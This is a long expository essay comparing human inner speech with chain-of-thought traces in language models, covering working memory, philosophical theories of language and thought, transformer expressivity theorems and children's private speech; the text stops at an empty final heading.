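# Inner speech in human deliberation and chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

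## What inner speech is and what a language model writes when it reasons

Inner speech is the experience of using language silently. Many people report it while they plan a day, keep a phone number in mind or talk themselves out of an impulse. Large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, now produce something that looks similar. Before answering a hard question, they write intermediate text called a chain of thought. In both cases, it is unclear how much the words contribute to the thinking. They might hold results needed a moment later, prompt the person or model to apply a rule, or describe a conclusion that some wordless process had already reached.

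Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head might silently say, "seven and eight, fifteen; five, carry one; four and three and one, eight; eighty-five." They recall from long-term memory that 7 + 8 = 15, but the 5 and the carried 1 belong only to this sum, so they have to keep both available while adding the tens. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, describe multidigit mental arithmetic as a series of simpler stages in which the person must briefly store partial results to reach the solution. In longer sums without pen and paper, according to *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, people rehearse the interim totals "sub-vocally", or in silent speech.

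A language model can write out the same sum. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to produce long addition in a fixed notation, and in that notation the trace (the chain of thought for one particular problem) would run:

```
4 7 + 3 8 , C: 0
4 + 3 , 5 C: 1
, 8 5 C: 0
0 8 5
```

The digit after "C:" is the carry. By the second line, the model has added 7 and 8, written the 5 and recorded a carry of 1, but has not yet added 4 and 3. The third line adds 4, 3 and the carried 1. A current model would more likely write a sentence in ordinary English, and for a sum this small it can also give the answer, 85, without writing any steps. So even when the model writes the steps, its answer may not depend on them, just as a person's answer may not depend on the sentence they say silently to themselves.

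### Varieties of inner speech

The definition above follows *Inner Speech* (2015), a widely cited review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) more cautiously describes a mental phenomenon that is "keyed to a natural language" and often available to introspection. The philosopher Langland-Hassan, in *Inner Speech*, shows that such wording is hard to tighten. Most researchers allow that inner speech can occur without anyone noticing it, so the definition cannot require "experience". But then a printed page would qualify as silent language, so the definition must require that the language be inner. People may also speak inwardly while they talk aloud, so it cannot require silence either. What remains is "inner language", which covers any language processing in the head. Langland-Hassan concludes that the definitions work as pointers,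 like a birdwatcher's list of markings for a species that nobody has classified yet. This makes inner speech harder to study, because no outward behaviour simply amounts to it and each method captures a somewhat different part of it.

Inner speech is distinct from private speech, which is talking to oneself aloud. Young children often do this while working on a task, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that inner speech develops from it. Some people report unsymbolized thinking, which is having a definite thought without words or images. Others report little or no inner speech. "Anendophasia" has been proposed as a name for this condition, but the name is disputed.

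Inner speech also varies, and *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) arranges the varieties along three dimensions, the first of which is condensation. This dimension runs from expanded inner speech, which comes in full sentences and often has the feel of a voice, to condensed inner speech, which consists of fragments. In an example from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, someone who thinks "interview" may mean the appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. Grandchamp and colleagues explain the difference through the stages of ordinary speaking. A speaker forms a message, then finds words and grammar for it, then plans the movements of the mouth. Inner speech can stop at any of these stages, and the earlier it stops, the more condensed it is. Fernyhough has proposed that inner speech is condensed by default and that stress or a difficult task makes it expand.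 But *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a revised scheme that drops condensation on the grounds that researchers can neither manipulate nor measure it.

The second dimension separates monologue from dialogue. Monologue has one voice, usually the person's own. Dialogue includes other voices, as when someone replays an argument or practises a future conversation. The third dimension runs from deliberate inner speech, such as repeating a shopping list, to spontaneous inner speech, such as the words that come up when the mind wanders.

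"Five, carry one" is deliberate, expanded monologue. So is most of the inner speech elicited by laboratory tasks, in which people usually hold digits in memory or silently judge whether two words rhyme. Langland-Hassan points out that a rhyme task can detect only inner speech that carries the sounds of words. If much everyday verbal thinking is condensed, these tasks miss it.

### The phonological loop

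The best-developed account of how silent words could hold a carried digit comes from research on working memory, the capacity to keep information at hand during a task. In the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974, the phonological loop handles verbal material. It has a store, which keeps the sounds of words for about two seconds, and a rehearsal process, which refreshes them by silently repeating them. Heard words enter the store directly, but a reader must first convert written words into sound by silently articulating them. Researchers can interfere with the loop through articulatory suppression, in which participants repeat an irrelevant word or syllable aloud during the task, making inner speech hard to use. Hitch and colleagues now leave open whether the sounds fade with time or disappear for some other reason. Hughes (2024), in *The phonological store of working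 memory*, argues that there is no separate store and that people remember a list by using the system that plans speech. On both accounts, though, a person can keep the carried 1 available by silently preparing to say it.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. To produce one token, a computer runs the whole text so far through the model's network once, which is called a forward pass. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, a fixed number of layers transform them one after another, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a trace of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes. Nye and colleagues pointed out that because the number of layers is fixed, the model cannot use more of them on a harder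 problem within a single pass, which limits what one pass can compute.

Later passes can look up some of the intermediate values from earlier passes, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result that emerges at the top of the network can therefore return to the bottom only as the token that the program picked, as the 1 after "C:" does in the trace above. That token is a definite 1 rather than something between 0 and 1, which Nye and colleagues expected to keep small errors from building up.

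*Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) expresses the procedure in symbols. Let x be the instructions and the question, z the trace and y the answer. The model first generates z with probability P(z | x), then y with probability P(y | x, z). A model that answers directly generates y with probability P(y | x). The experiments on models test how much P(y | x, z) depends on the content of z. If it stays about the same whatever text replaces z, the content of the trace has little effect on the answer.

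At first, models wrote such text only when prompted to. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained it by putting a few worked examples before the question. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In an ordinary prompt, the example would give only the answer, 11. In a chain-of-thought prompt, it first works through the steps: 2 cans of 3 are 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then answers a new question in the same way. Wei and colleagues chose the name "chain of thought" partly because solutions and explanations usually come after an answer, whereas this text comes before it. They left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) objects that the paper's title dropped this caution and that the field adopted the word anyway.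 Below, a model's "reasoning" means this text, and whether the network actually reasons remains an open question.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought without any examples in the prompt, usually because developers have trained them to by reinforcement learning, a method that makes well-scored outputs more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question its model R1-Zero produced sixteen outputs, each with a reasoning part and an answer part between tags. Fixed rules gave one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for using the tags properly. No rule scored what the reasoning said. The training then compared each output with the others for the same question. If output i earned reward rᵢ, its "advantage" was

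Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the training made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The advantage belongs to the output as a whole, so an idle remark in a successful trace gets the same encouragement as the decisive step. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added conversational examples of reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces easier to read. None of these rewards pays for an accurate description of how the network reached its answer.

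Some products show the reasoning trace to the user and others hide it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls a hidden trace an "inner monologue" and describes it as reminiscent of what people report when they reflect on themselves. The resemblance is limited for research purposes, because even a hidden trace is stored in a file. Its developer can read all of it, delete a line and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person's inner speech.

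### Amortized steps and what chaining them adds

An adult who knows that 7 + 8 = 15 no longer counts up from seven, because childhood practice has made the answer automatic. Amortized computation is a fast mapping of this kind from problem to answer, which the learner acquires through effort during training or practice. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which takes the idea from the cognitive scientists Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman, describes a forward pass as a "cached approximation" of deliberation that happened during training. (In statistics, the term refers more narrowly to training a network to approximate a probability distribution that is too hard to calculate, and *Brevity* claims only an analogy.) Written reasoning then seems to be the opposite, since the model has to do it again for every question. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) also objects to this repeated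 computation.

This accounting is correct, but it wrongly suggests that people and models must choose between reasoning and amortization. A forward pass produces each token of a trace, and each forward pass is an amortized step. The model that writes "5 C: 1" after 7 and 8 has learned that mapping much as the adult has. Training has also taught it which kind of step to write next. A chain of thought is therefore a series of amortized steps linked by text, and we need to explain what the linking contributes.

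Long addition illustrates how large that contribution could be. A single column holds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, few enough to memorize. A thinker who knows these cases and can pass the carry from one column to the next can add any of the about eight million billion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, including pairs they never practiced.

The link need not be in words, though. Hitch and colleagues note that people trained on the abacus report calculating with an imagined one. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model first pass its internal numerical states from step to step without turning them into tokens, then switch to written reasoning to check the work. So even when taking more steps helps, putting them into language may not be the reason.

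### Three roles for the words

In the *workspace role*, words hold intermediate results that later steps need. The philosopher Wade Munroe, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thinks some human reasoning requires this. Someone who carries a number in arithmetic recites its name to keep it in working memory. On Baddeley's model, as Munroe understands it, only the sound of the word stays there, so the person has to interpret the sound as a number again before using it. If so, the inner speech is a necessary part of the reasoning. The argument is weakest in its premise about storage, because a person who can hold the quantity itself, or a picture of it, doesn't need the word.

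The clearest sign of a workspace is an answer that changes to match the stored item. If the model's trace is a workspace, changing the carry in it from 1 to 0 should lead the model to answer 75. A different wrong answer is weaker evidence, because odd text may disrupt a model for other reasons. With people, experimenters can only block the words, through articulatory suppression. If inner speech is a workspace, suppression should impair sums with a carry more than sums without one. It should also impair sums with a carry more than an equally demanding task without language does, such as tapping a pattern.

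Words can also help without holding any result, by playing a *self-cueing role*. A thinker learns nothing new from saying "now the tens" or "leave it alone", but saying it may help them apply the right rule at the right moment. Several philosophers in Vygotsky's line compare this to directing another person's attention by speaking to them. If the words work this way, losing them should hurt most when it is easy to lose track of the rule, such as when alternating between adding and subtracting, and a plus or minus sign on the page should largely make up for the loss. For a model, the corresponding evidence would be a short reminder that contains no partial result but changes which step comes next.

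In the *report role*, words describe or justify a result that the thinker reached without them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cautiously compares model traces to the confabulated stories people tell when they are unaware of what drove their behaviour. One sign of a report is that the answer was settled before the words began and stays the same when the words are changed. Another is that the stated reason omits something that was shown to have shifted the answer, such as a hint that an experimenter slipped into the question. This second sign concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the answer. A report can be perfectly faithful, and even an unfaithful one can contain correct arithmetic. For example, someone who simply remembered that 47 + 38 is 85 might explain it with correct column-by-column addition that they didn't use to get the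 answer. A trace that served as a workspace may also leave out part of what led to the answer.

The same verbal thought can serve all three roles. "Carry one" keeps the 1 in mind and reminds the person to add it to the tens. If someone then asks how they got 85, the same words can serve as the explanation. An experiment may therefore find that a phrase has one role without ruling out the others. Which role matters may also depend on the task. If the carry is pencilled above the tens column, the person no longer has to hold the 1 in mind but may still need reminding to add it.

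## Theories of what words add to thinking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have proposed that inner speech expresses thoughts, helps thinking along or, at least sometimes, is itself a thought. A theorist can accept more than one of these views. Much of the disagreement is about how much thinking would be possible without words. For the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, theorems partly answer the same question.

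### Words as the medium of thought

The philosopher Christopher Gauker makes the strongest claim, that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech. He takes inner speech to be brain events that are themselves words of English or another natural language. The voice people seem to hear is only an image of these events, so someone who never hears one may still think in words. Surveys in which people report no inner voice therefore don't refute the theory. Experiments that block silent articulation probably don't either, since the brain events might continue regardless. The main evidence against the theory would be cases in which people lose their language but still reason with concepts.

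Peter Carruthers (2002, 2006) proposed a narrower role for language, which is to combine information from separate mental systems. On his account, the mind contains specialised systems, or modules, that share little information. One might register the shape of a room and another its colours. A sentence can combine their outputs because grammar lets "left of" and "the blue wall" join in one phrase, and the modules can then take the whole sentence as input. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, cites experiments by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues that fit this idea. Adults who were repeating sentences were worse at orienting themselves when they had to combine a room's geometry with other information.

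Willem Levelt's influential theory of speaking poses a problem for Carruthers's original idea. In Levelt's theory, a speaker starts from a message that has a conceptual structure but no words yet. If that is right, something has already combined "left of" and "the blue wall" by the time the person finds the words, and the sentence only expresses the combination. In his later work, Carruthers is closer to Levelt. He treats an inner sentence as expressing a belief, and as the way a person first learns that they hold it. José Luis Bermúdez keeps a little more of Carruthers's original idea by suggesting that a thought can become more precise as the person puts it into words.

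### Words as tools for deliberation

Andy Clark's position is easier to defend because it concerns what words make easier rather than what they make possible. In a 1998 essay, Clark argued that putting a thought into words turns it into an object that the thinker can inspect and rework. For example, someone silently drafting a reply to a hard question may notice that it misses the point. Buckner identifies six functions of language in Clark's essay. Words help people remember, direct their attention, and pick out the features of a scene that their culture considers worth naming. They also let people settle plans in advance, adopt solutions they would not have reached alone, and treat ideas as separate units that can be recombined.

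A diagram or a row of pebbles can also serve some of these purposes. Clark's argument therefore suggests only that people without inner speech will rely on other aids, or do worse on tasks where words are the most convenient aid. It gives no reason to expect that they cannot think.

Keith Frankish describes how inner sentences could drive a decision. Someone invited to a party by colleagues silently asks, "What will it be like?" The question automatically triggers memories of earlier parties and a prediction that Henry, an annoying colleague, will come. The person says inwardly, "Henry will probably be there", which triggers an automatic estimate of how tiring he would be, and they decide to stay at home. On this account, slow deliberation is a series of fast processes that pass sentences to one another. A language model's chain of thought has the same form, with text linking its amortized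 steps.

Frankish concludes that the sentences are part of the thinking. That requires each sentence to cause the next step, but the prediction about Henry might instead produce the sentence and the sense of dread separately, in which case the sentence is only a report. The person would feel no difference between the two cases. Frankish's second argument avoids this problem. Saying "I will go to the gym today" to oneself can commit the speaker to going, much as a promise to someone else would. On this view, the inner sentence is the commitment rather than a description of one.

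### Language as a means of communication

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson oppose the medium view in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024). They cite people with severe aphasia who can still reason, and brain imaging that separates language from other kinds of thinking. They also argue from the design of languages, in which common words tend to be short and words that depend on each other tend to be close together. Both features make sentences easier to produce and understand.

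The argument from design is evidence about the pressures that shaped languages over many generations, but much weaker evidence about how people use a language once they have learned it. Even if number words spread because people needed to tell each other quantities, a person can still repeat "one" silently to remember a carried digit. The argument from aphasia is more direct. It challenges Gauker's view, which implies that losing language should mean losing conceptual thought, but hardly affects Clark's. The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets the experiments as showing that inner speech helps with planning, switching tasks and holding back impulses but isn't essential to any of them, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson could accept.

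Gennari (2025), in *Situating language in higher-order cognition*, takes a middle position, arguing that people use language when it suits their goal and the demands of the task. When several procedures would work, they tend to choose the one they expect to take the least effort. This could explain why language affects performance in some experiments and not others. But it could also explain almost any result after the fact, so Gennari asks for theories that predict in advance which tasks will draw on language.

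### What a transformer can compute in one pass

For transformers, such predictions exist. They come from comparing a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turn bits into other bits. The circuit class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under the following limits as the input length n grows:

- The depth, meaning the longest path from input to output, stays constant.
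- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each may read any number of inputs.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it must answer immediately. These are problems that can be solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with MAJORITY gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). They replace each operation in each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The total depth is constant because the number of layers is constant. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages over the whole input.

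Adding and multiplying long numbers are both in TC⁰. When adding, a circuit can compute all the carries in parallel, so in principle long addition does not require writing them down, although doing so is natural for a person or a model that has learned the schoolbook method.

### Five cups

Tracking five cups as someone swaps them appears to be different. Cups A to E start in positions 1 to 5, and each instruction is to swap the cups in two positions.

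| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 3 | E D C A B |
| 1 and 4 | A D C E B |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap. A model that can make one swap and write down the result can therefore follow any number of swaps.

A model that answers immediately has to get from the list to the last line in one pass. It could merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on, rather than take the swaps one by one. This takes three rounds for six swaps, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

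Some tasks have a shortcut that stops this growth. A circuit finding the remainder when the sum of a list is divided by seven can count everything at once, because the order of the numbers makes no difference. Order does matter when swapping cups. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 turns A B C D E into C B D A E, while the same swaps in reverse order give D B A C E. For up to four cups, mathematicians can break the problem into a fixed number of stages that each need only counting. This doesn't work for five cups, because counting the swaps shows whether their number is odd or even, which narrows the 120 possible orders to 60, but the method can't narrow them further.

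David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two inputs and depth grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The problem is no easier when the list contains only swaps, as with the cups, because any rearrangement of five items takes at most four swaps. A constant-depth method for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, making TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can decide whether the cups end in their original order if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the transformer cannot do this when it writes nothing.

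### How much text is enough

The same paper shows why writing helps in general. Once the network has written a result, the next pass can use all its layers to build on it. Li and colleagues use each token to record the output of one gate, so a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates.

A very short text adds almost nothing. If a model writes only about log n tokens for an input of length n, there are so few possible texts that a wide circuit of constant depth can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that longer texts add more. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a device that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. The cup puzzle is an automaton with 120 states, one for each order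 of the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that transformers of constant size can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing out derivations in ordinary notation, without needing a special code.

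### From the theorems to trained models

These results depend on idealisations. They assume that depth stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need slightly modified versions of attention and normalisation. If the internal numbers have a constant number of bits, a single pass falls into the smaller class AC⁰, which lacks MAJORITY gates and cannot determine whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s. A single pass then cannot track even two cups through a long series of swaps, since that depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

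For the more generous log n bits, the limit on five cups depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls this widely believed but unproven. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ contains everything in P as an open question. Such statements should be dated, because AI is now settling old problems in the field. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question.

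Even without these caveats, the theorems would not show what a trained model does. Training may not find weights that solve a problem, even if a proof shows that such weights exist. Proofs that every fixed-depth network fails concern sufficiently long inputs, and real questions may be short. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to trained models a central challenge.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. To test whether the steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, they added a "hint" condition. Training supplied the correct intermediate orders as targets, but the model could not write them down and read them back. Only the models that wrote the steps did well, which ruled out that explanation.

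He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many successive rearrangements of five items a network can track in one pass. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. Networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively. Networks that wrote every intermediate result were perfectly accurate at every length tested, up to 128. Trained networks therefore do have a single-pass limit, and it rises with depth roughly as the theory suggests.

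Their test of larger models is harder to interpret. They gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same puzzle in English, described as an object turned through a series of rotations. With its full reasoning, the largest model named the right final orientation in 62% of cases with four rotations. Without it, no model got above 3%. He and colleagues present this as agreeing with their theorems, but limited depth cannot explain the failures at four rotations, because a two-layer network can follow eight. Without written reasoning, the models also did equally badly on a version that can be solved by counting. More likely, training had never taught them to do either task in one pass. A model may therefore need written steps even on problems where no theorem requires them.

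The theorems also leave open whether the steps must be words. He and colleagues point out that nothing in their proofs requires a trace to be readable or faithful. It only has to carry information from one pass to the next. Meaningless filler cannot do this because its content is fixed in advance, so it makes a computation wider but not deeper. The results also do not carry over to people. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the transformer's limits to its lack of recurrent connections, which would feed a network's later states back into earlier ones. Brains have such connections, so a person could in principle update the cups many times without naming any of them.

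### Steps that join separate experiences

In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman give a reason for intermediate steps that concerns learning rather than depth. People and language models mostly encounter facts in small overlapping groups, so they may never encounter two related things together. Intermediate steps can connect the two through a third thing that the learner has encountered with each.

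Suppose a model learns about farms from two sets of records. One lists each farm's valley and soil, and the other lists soil and crop, but no record mentions both valley and crop. Half the farms are in the north valley, where 90% have clay soil, and half are in the south valley, where 10% do. Rice grows on 80% of clay farms and 20% of the others. How likely is a northern farm to grow rice? The model has seen no examples that pair valleys with crops, so if it answers directly it tends to fall back on the overall rate, which is 50%. If it first states the soil and then the crop, it uses two relations that it has learned well:

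P(rice | north) = P(clay | north) × P(rice | clay) + P(other | north) × P(rice | other)
= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A single forward pass has more than enough depth for this sum, but the model has had no training example that would have taught it to do the sum silently. Prystawski, Li and Goodman proved a version of this result for an idealised learner. They then trained transformers on artificial data and found that intermediate steps helped when the data covered only local groups of related variables. Buckner describes the effect as stitching together islands of probability.

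The method requires that the valley affect the crop only through the soil. If northern farmers also grew rice because a nearby mill bought it, 74% would be too low. The model must also choose a relevant intermediate step, since the colour of the barn would not help.

Unlike the depth theorems, this argument also applies to people. Frankish's party guest has never been to this particular party, but knows that Henry comes to such parties and what an evening with Henry is like. Thinking of Henry connects these two pieces of knowledge. A mental picture of him would connect them just as well as the sentence, so the argument supports taking the intermediate step but doesn't show that the step has to be verbal.

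### Language models as inner speech

David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers chain of thought at least analogous to thinking out loud, because the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. Buckner instead suggests treating the whole language model as the inner speech of a larger system, in which other components would supply perception, memory, imagination and goals. The model's text would coordinate these components, much as Carruthers once proposed that inner speech coordinates the modules of the human mind.

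One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. In one simulated task, a person asks it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. A vision component adds a description of the scene to a shared text, the language model adds a goal and a first action, and another component records whether the action succeeded. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. Separate components can therefore coordinate through ordinary sentences. But the designers built these components to exchange text, so the system's success is not evidence that the parts of a human mind communicate this way.

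Buckner does not claim that inner speech is the only medium of reasoning, mainly because some people report almost none but still reason. He also takes seriously an objection from Langland-Hassan. If an episode of inner speech represents only the sounds of words, the systems that receive it still have to interpret them, and it is unclear how broadcasting the sounds would help. Buckner thinks artificial systems could make this an empirical question, since researchers can check whether the other components use the text's meaning.

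Others reject the comparison with thought. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought only constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training. But a model can compute an answer by imitating. If it has learned to imitate people who write down the new order of the cups after each swap, and it does so accurately, it will find where the cups are.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues raise a stronger objection in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They argue that training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to ensure that the intermediate text means what it appears to mean. Models can reach correct answers after invalid steps, and some learn well even from traces that make no sense. Kambhampati and colleagues propose treating the intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct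 answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret them. They argue that calling these tokens thoughts leads users to trust an answer because the text before it looks careful, and leads researchers to treat a long trace as a sign of hard thinking.

This is compatible with the theorems, which require the text to carry information, but not necessarily through its English meaning. It is a good reason not to assume that a trace means what it seems to, though the obvious reading may still be correct in a particular case. One can test that reading in the same way as for a carried digit. If one changes the line after the second swap from C E A D B to C E A B D, a model that uses the line the way a human reader would should end with A B C E D instead of A D C E B.

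## Children who talk to themselves and how the talk becomes silent

Nobody can record a person's inner speech, but young children say aloud much of what they tell themselves. Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968), in *Private Speech*, describe David, a boy of three and a half, building with a construction toy while an observer sat across the room. He said "The wheels go here" twice, then said he had to start again. He asked why he had wanted to do that and answered his own question. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1920s about whether talk like this helps the child.

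### Piaget and Vygotsky

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called children's talk to themselves egocentric speech and found that it made up 40 to 70% of the spontaneous talk of five- and six-year-olds. On his account, young children cannot yet separate their own view of a situation from a listener's and have little wish to share information, so much of what they say fails as communication. He thought egocentric speech accompanied their play without changing it and disappeared as they learned to hold real conversations.

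Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, argued that development runs the other way and that speech is social from the start. A parent helping with a jigsaw might say "try the corner first", and the child tries the corner. Later the child gives themselves the same kind of instruction, first aloud and eventually in silence. In this theory, private speech already works as inner speech but still sounds like conversation. Vygotsky compared its disappearance to a child who stops counting on their fingers but continues to count in their head.

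The theories make opposite predictions about how children talk when nobody can understand them. If egocentric speech comes from a failure to adapt to listeners, children who don't have to adapt should produce more of it. If it comes from not yet separating talk to oneself from talk to others, taking away the listeners should reduce it. Vygotsky measured the share of egocentric speech among ordinary playmates, then put the same children with others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. The share fell to zero in most cases and about eightfold in the rest. It fell about sixfold when the children were alone or among strangers, and more than fivefold when distance, loud noise or an instruction to whisper kept them from speaking normally.

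This is hard to reconcile with Piaget's explanation, but it shows only that the talk depends on a possible listener, not that it guides the child. Even that dependence can hold only for a stage of childhood because, as Kohlberg and colleagues point out, adults talk to themselves mostly when they are alone.

### Does private speech rise before it falls?

Piaget's theory implies that private speech declines steadily as a child matures, while Vygotsky's implies that it first increases and then declines as it becomes silent. Kohlberg and colleagues tested these predictions. In one study, students followed 28 children for two hours each at school or preschool. Private speech made up 32% of remarks by four-year-olds and 11% of remarks by children aged six or seven. In another, 112 children aged 4 to 10 made sticker designs beside an adult who said very little. The share was 18% at age four and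 fell mostly between seven and ten.

Both theories are consistent with a decline after age four. The evidence for an earlier rise came from comparing children of different ability. Bright four-year-olds talked to themselves more than average four-year-olds, but among older children the average ones talked to themselves more. This pattern fits the idea that private speech rises and falls with mental age, because bright children would then pass the peak sooner. If private speech were simply a sign of immaturity, the bright children should have used less of it at every age. When Kohlberg and colleagues observed 26 of the children again a year later, private speech had tended to increase among average children up to about age seven, while among bright children it had held steady or declined. These age trends are rough, since some age groups had only five children.

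In the same follow-up they sorted the talk into kinds, which they expected to develop roughly in the order shown here.

| Kind of private speech | Example | Trend from age 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Word play, and remarks to objects | "Get back there", to a sticky piece of paper | Infrequent, declining |
| Describing one's own activity | "I'm playing with this" | Declining |
| Questions the child answers | Asking why the toy must come apart, then explaining | Rare, highest at 8 |
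| Self-guiding comments | "The wheels go here" | Highest at 6 |
| Muttering | Too quiet to make out | Rising, the most common kind at 8 and 9 |

As self-guiding comments declined, muttering took their place, which is what one would expect if the talk was turning into inner speech. The table is also relevant to what the words do. A self-guiding comment comes before an action and could cue it, whereas a description comes during or after the action and is closer to a report. But observers had the most trouble telling these two kinds apart. "The wheels go here" could be either, depending on whether David had already decided where to put them.

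Later research broadly supports the decline. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (2019), a review, puts the peak of private speech between ages four and seven. But Doebel, Andersen-Green and Munakata (2017), in *Talking to Ourselves to Engage Control*, found hardly any change between ages five and seven. They gave 86 children memory, attention and planning tasks. The only measure of self-talk that changed with age was whispering and muttering on the attention task, which became less common. They also estimated silent speech by testing how much worse children remembered a series of pictures when the names sounded alike, as "clock" and "clown" do. Children correctly recalled 65% of these pictures and 72% of those with dissimilar names, so some were evidently using the names to remember. This difference did not grow with age.

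Two years may be too short to detect the change. Doebel and colleagues note that Winsler and Naglieri (2003) did find less overt self-talk at older ages in a large sample aged 5 to 17. The shift to silence is gradual and incomplete. The psychologist Laura Berk and her colleagues observed high levels of private speech well into the primary school years, and many adults still talk themselves through a difficult job.

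### Talk on harder tasks

Vygotsky reported that private speech nearly doubled when children ran into difficulties. Kohlberg and colleagues tested this with 34 American and Norwegian children aged about four and a half to five. The children strung beads, did an 11-piece jigsaw, built a tower of 15 blocks and finally tried a 22-piece jigsaw. They talked to themselves more during the jigsaws than during the other tasks, and most during the harder jigsaw. Nationality and sex made no significant difference.

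How much children talk to themselves seems to depend more on how much thinking a task requires than on how hard they find it. The block tower drew more complaints about difficulty than the easy jigsaw (11 compared with 6) but less private speech, which is some evidence against the idea that private speech is grumbling caused by frustration with hard tasks. However, the experiment wasn't perfectly controlled, because every child did the tasks in the same order and the mother was usually in the room for only the first two.

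If private speech is a tool, there should also be a point where a task is too hard for talking to help. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private Speech on an Executive Task*, looked for that point in 46 children aged five and six. They used the Tower of London, a puzzle with three coloured balls and three pegs of different heights, which hold three balls, two balls and one ball. The child copies a target arrangement by moving one ball at a time. Each child tried four puzzles, which needed at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 moves, and a different set of four a week later. The advantage over jigsaws is that a harder puzzle looks no more complicated than an easy one.

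If d is the difficulty, the prediction is a curve of the form

rate of private speech = a + bd + cd²,

with c negative, so that the rate rises and then falls. Fernyhough and Fradley found a quadratic relation, in line with this prediction. They did not find the expected shift towards self-guiding talk on harder puzzles. The children also always worked from the easiest puzzle to the hardest. If they were getting tired or bored by the fourth one, that could have reduced their talking too.

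### Whether the talk helps

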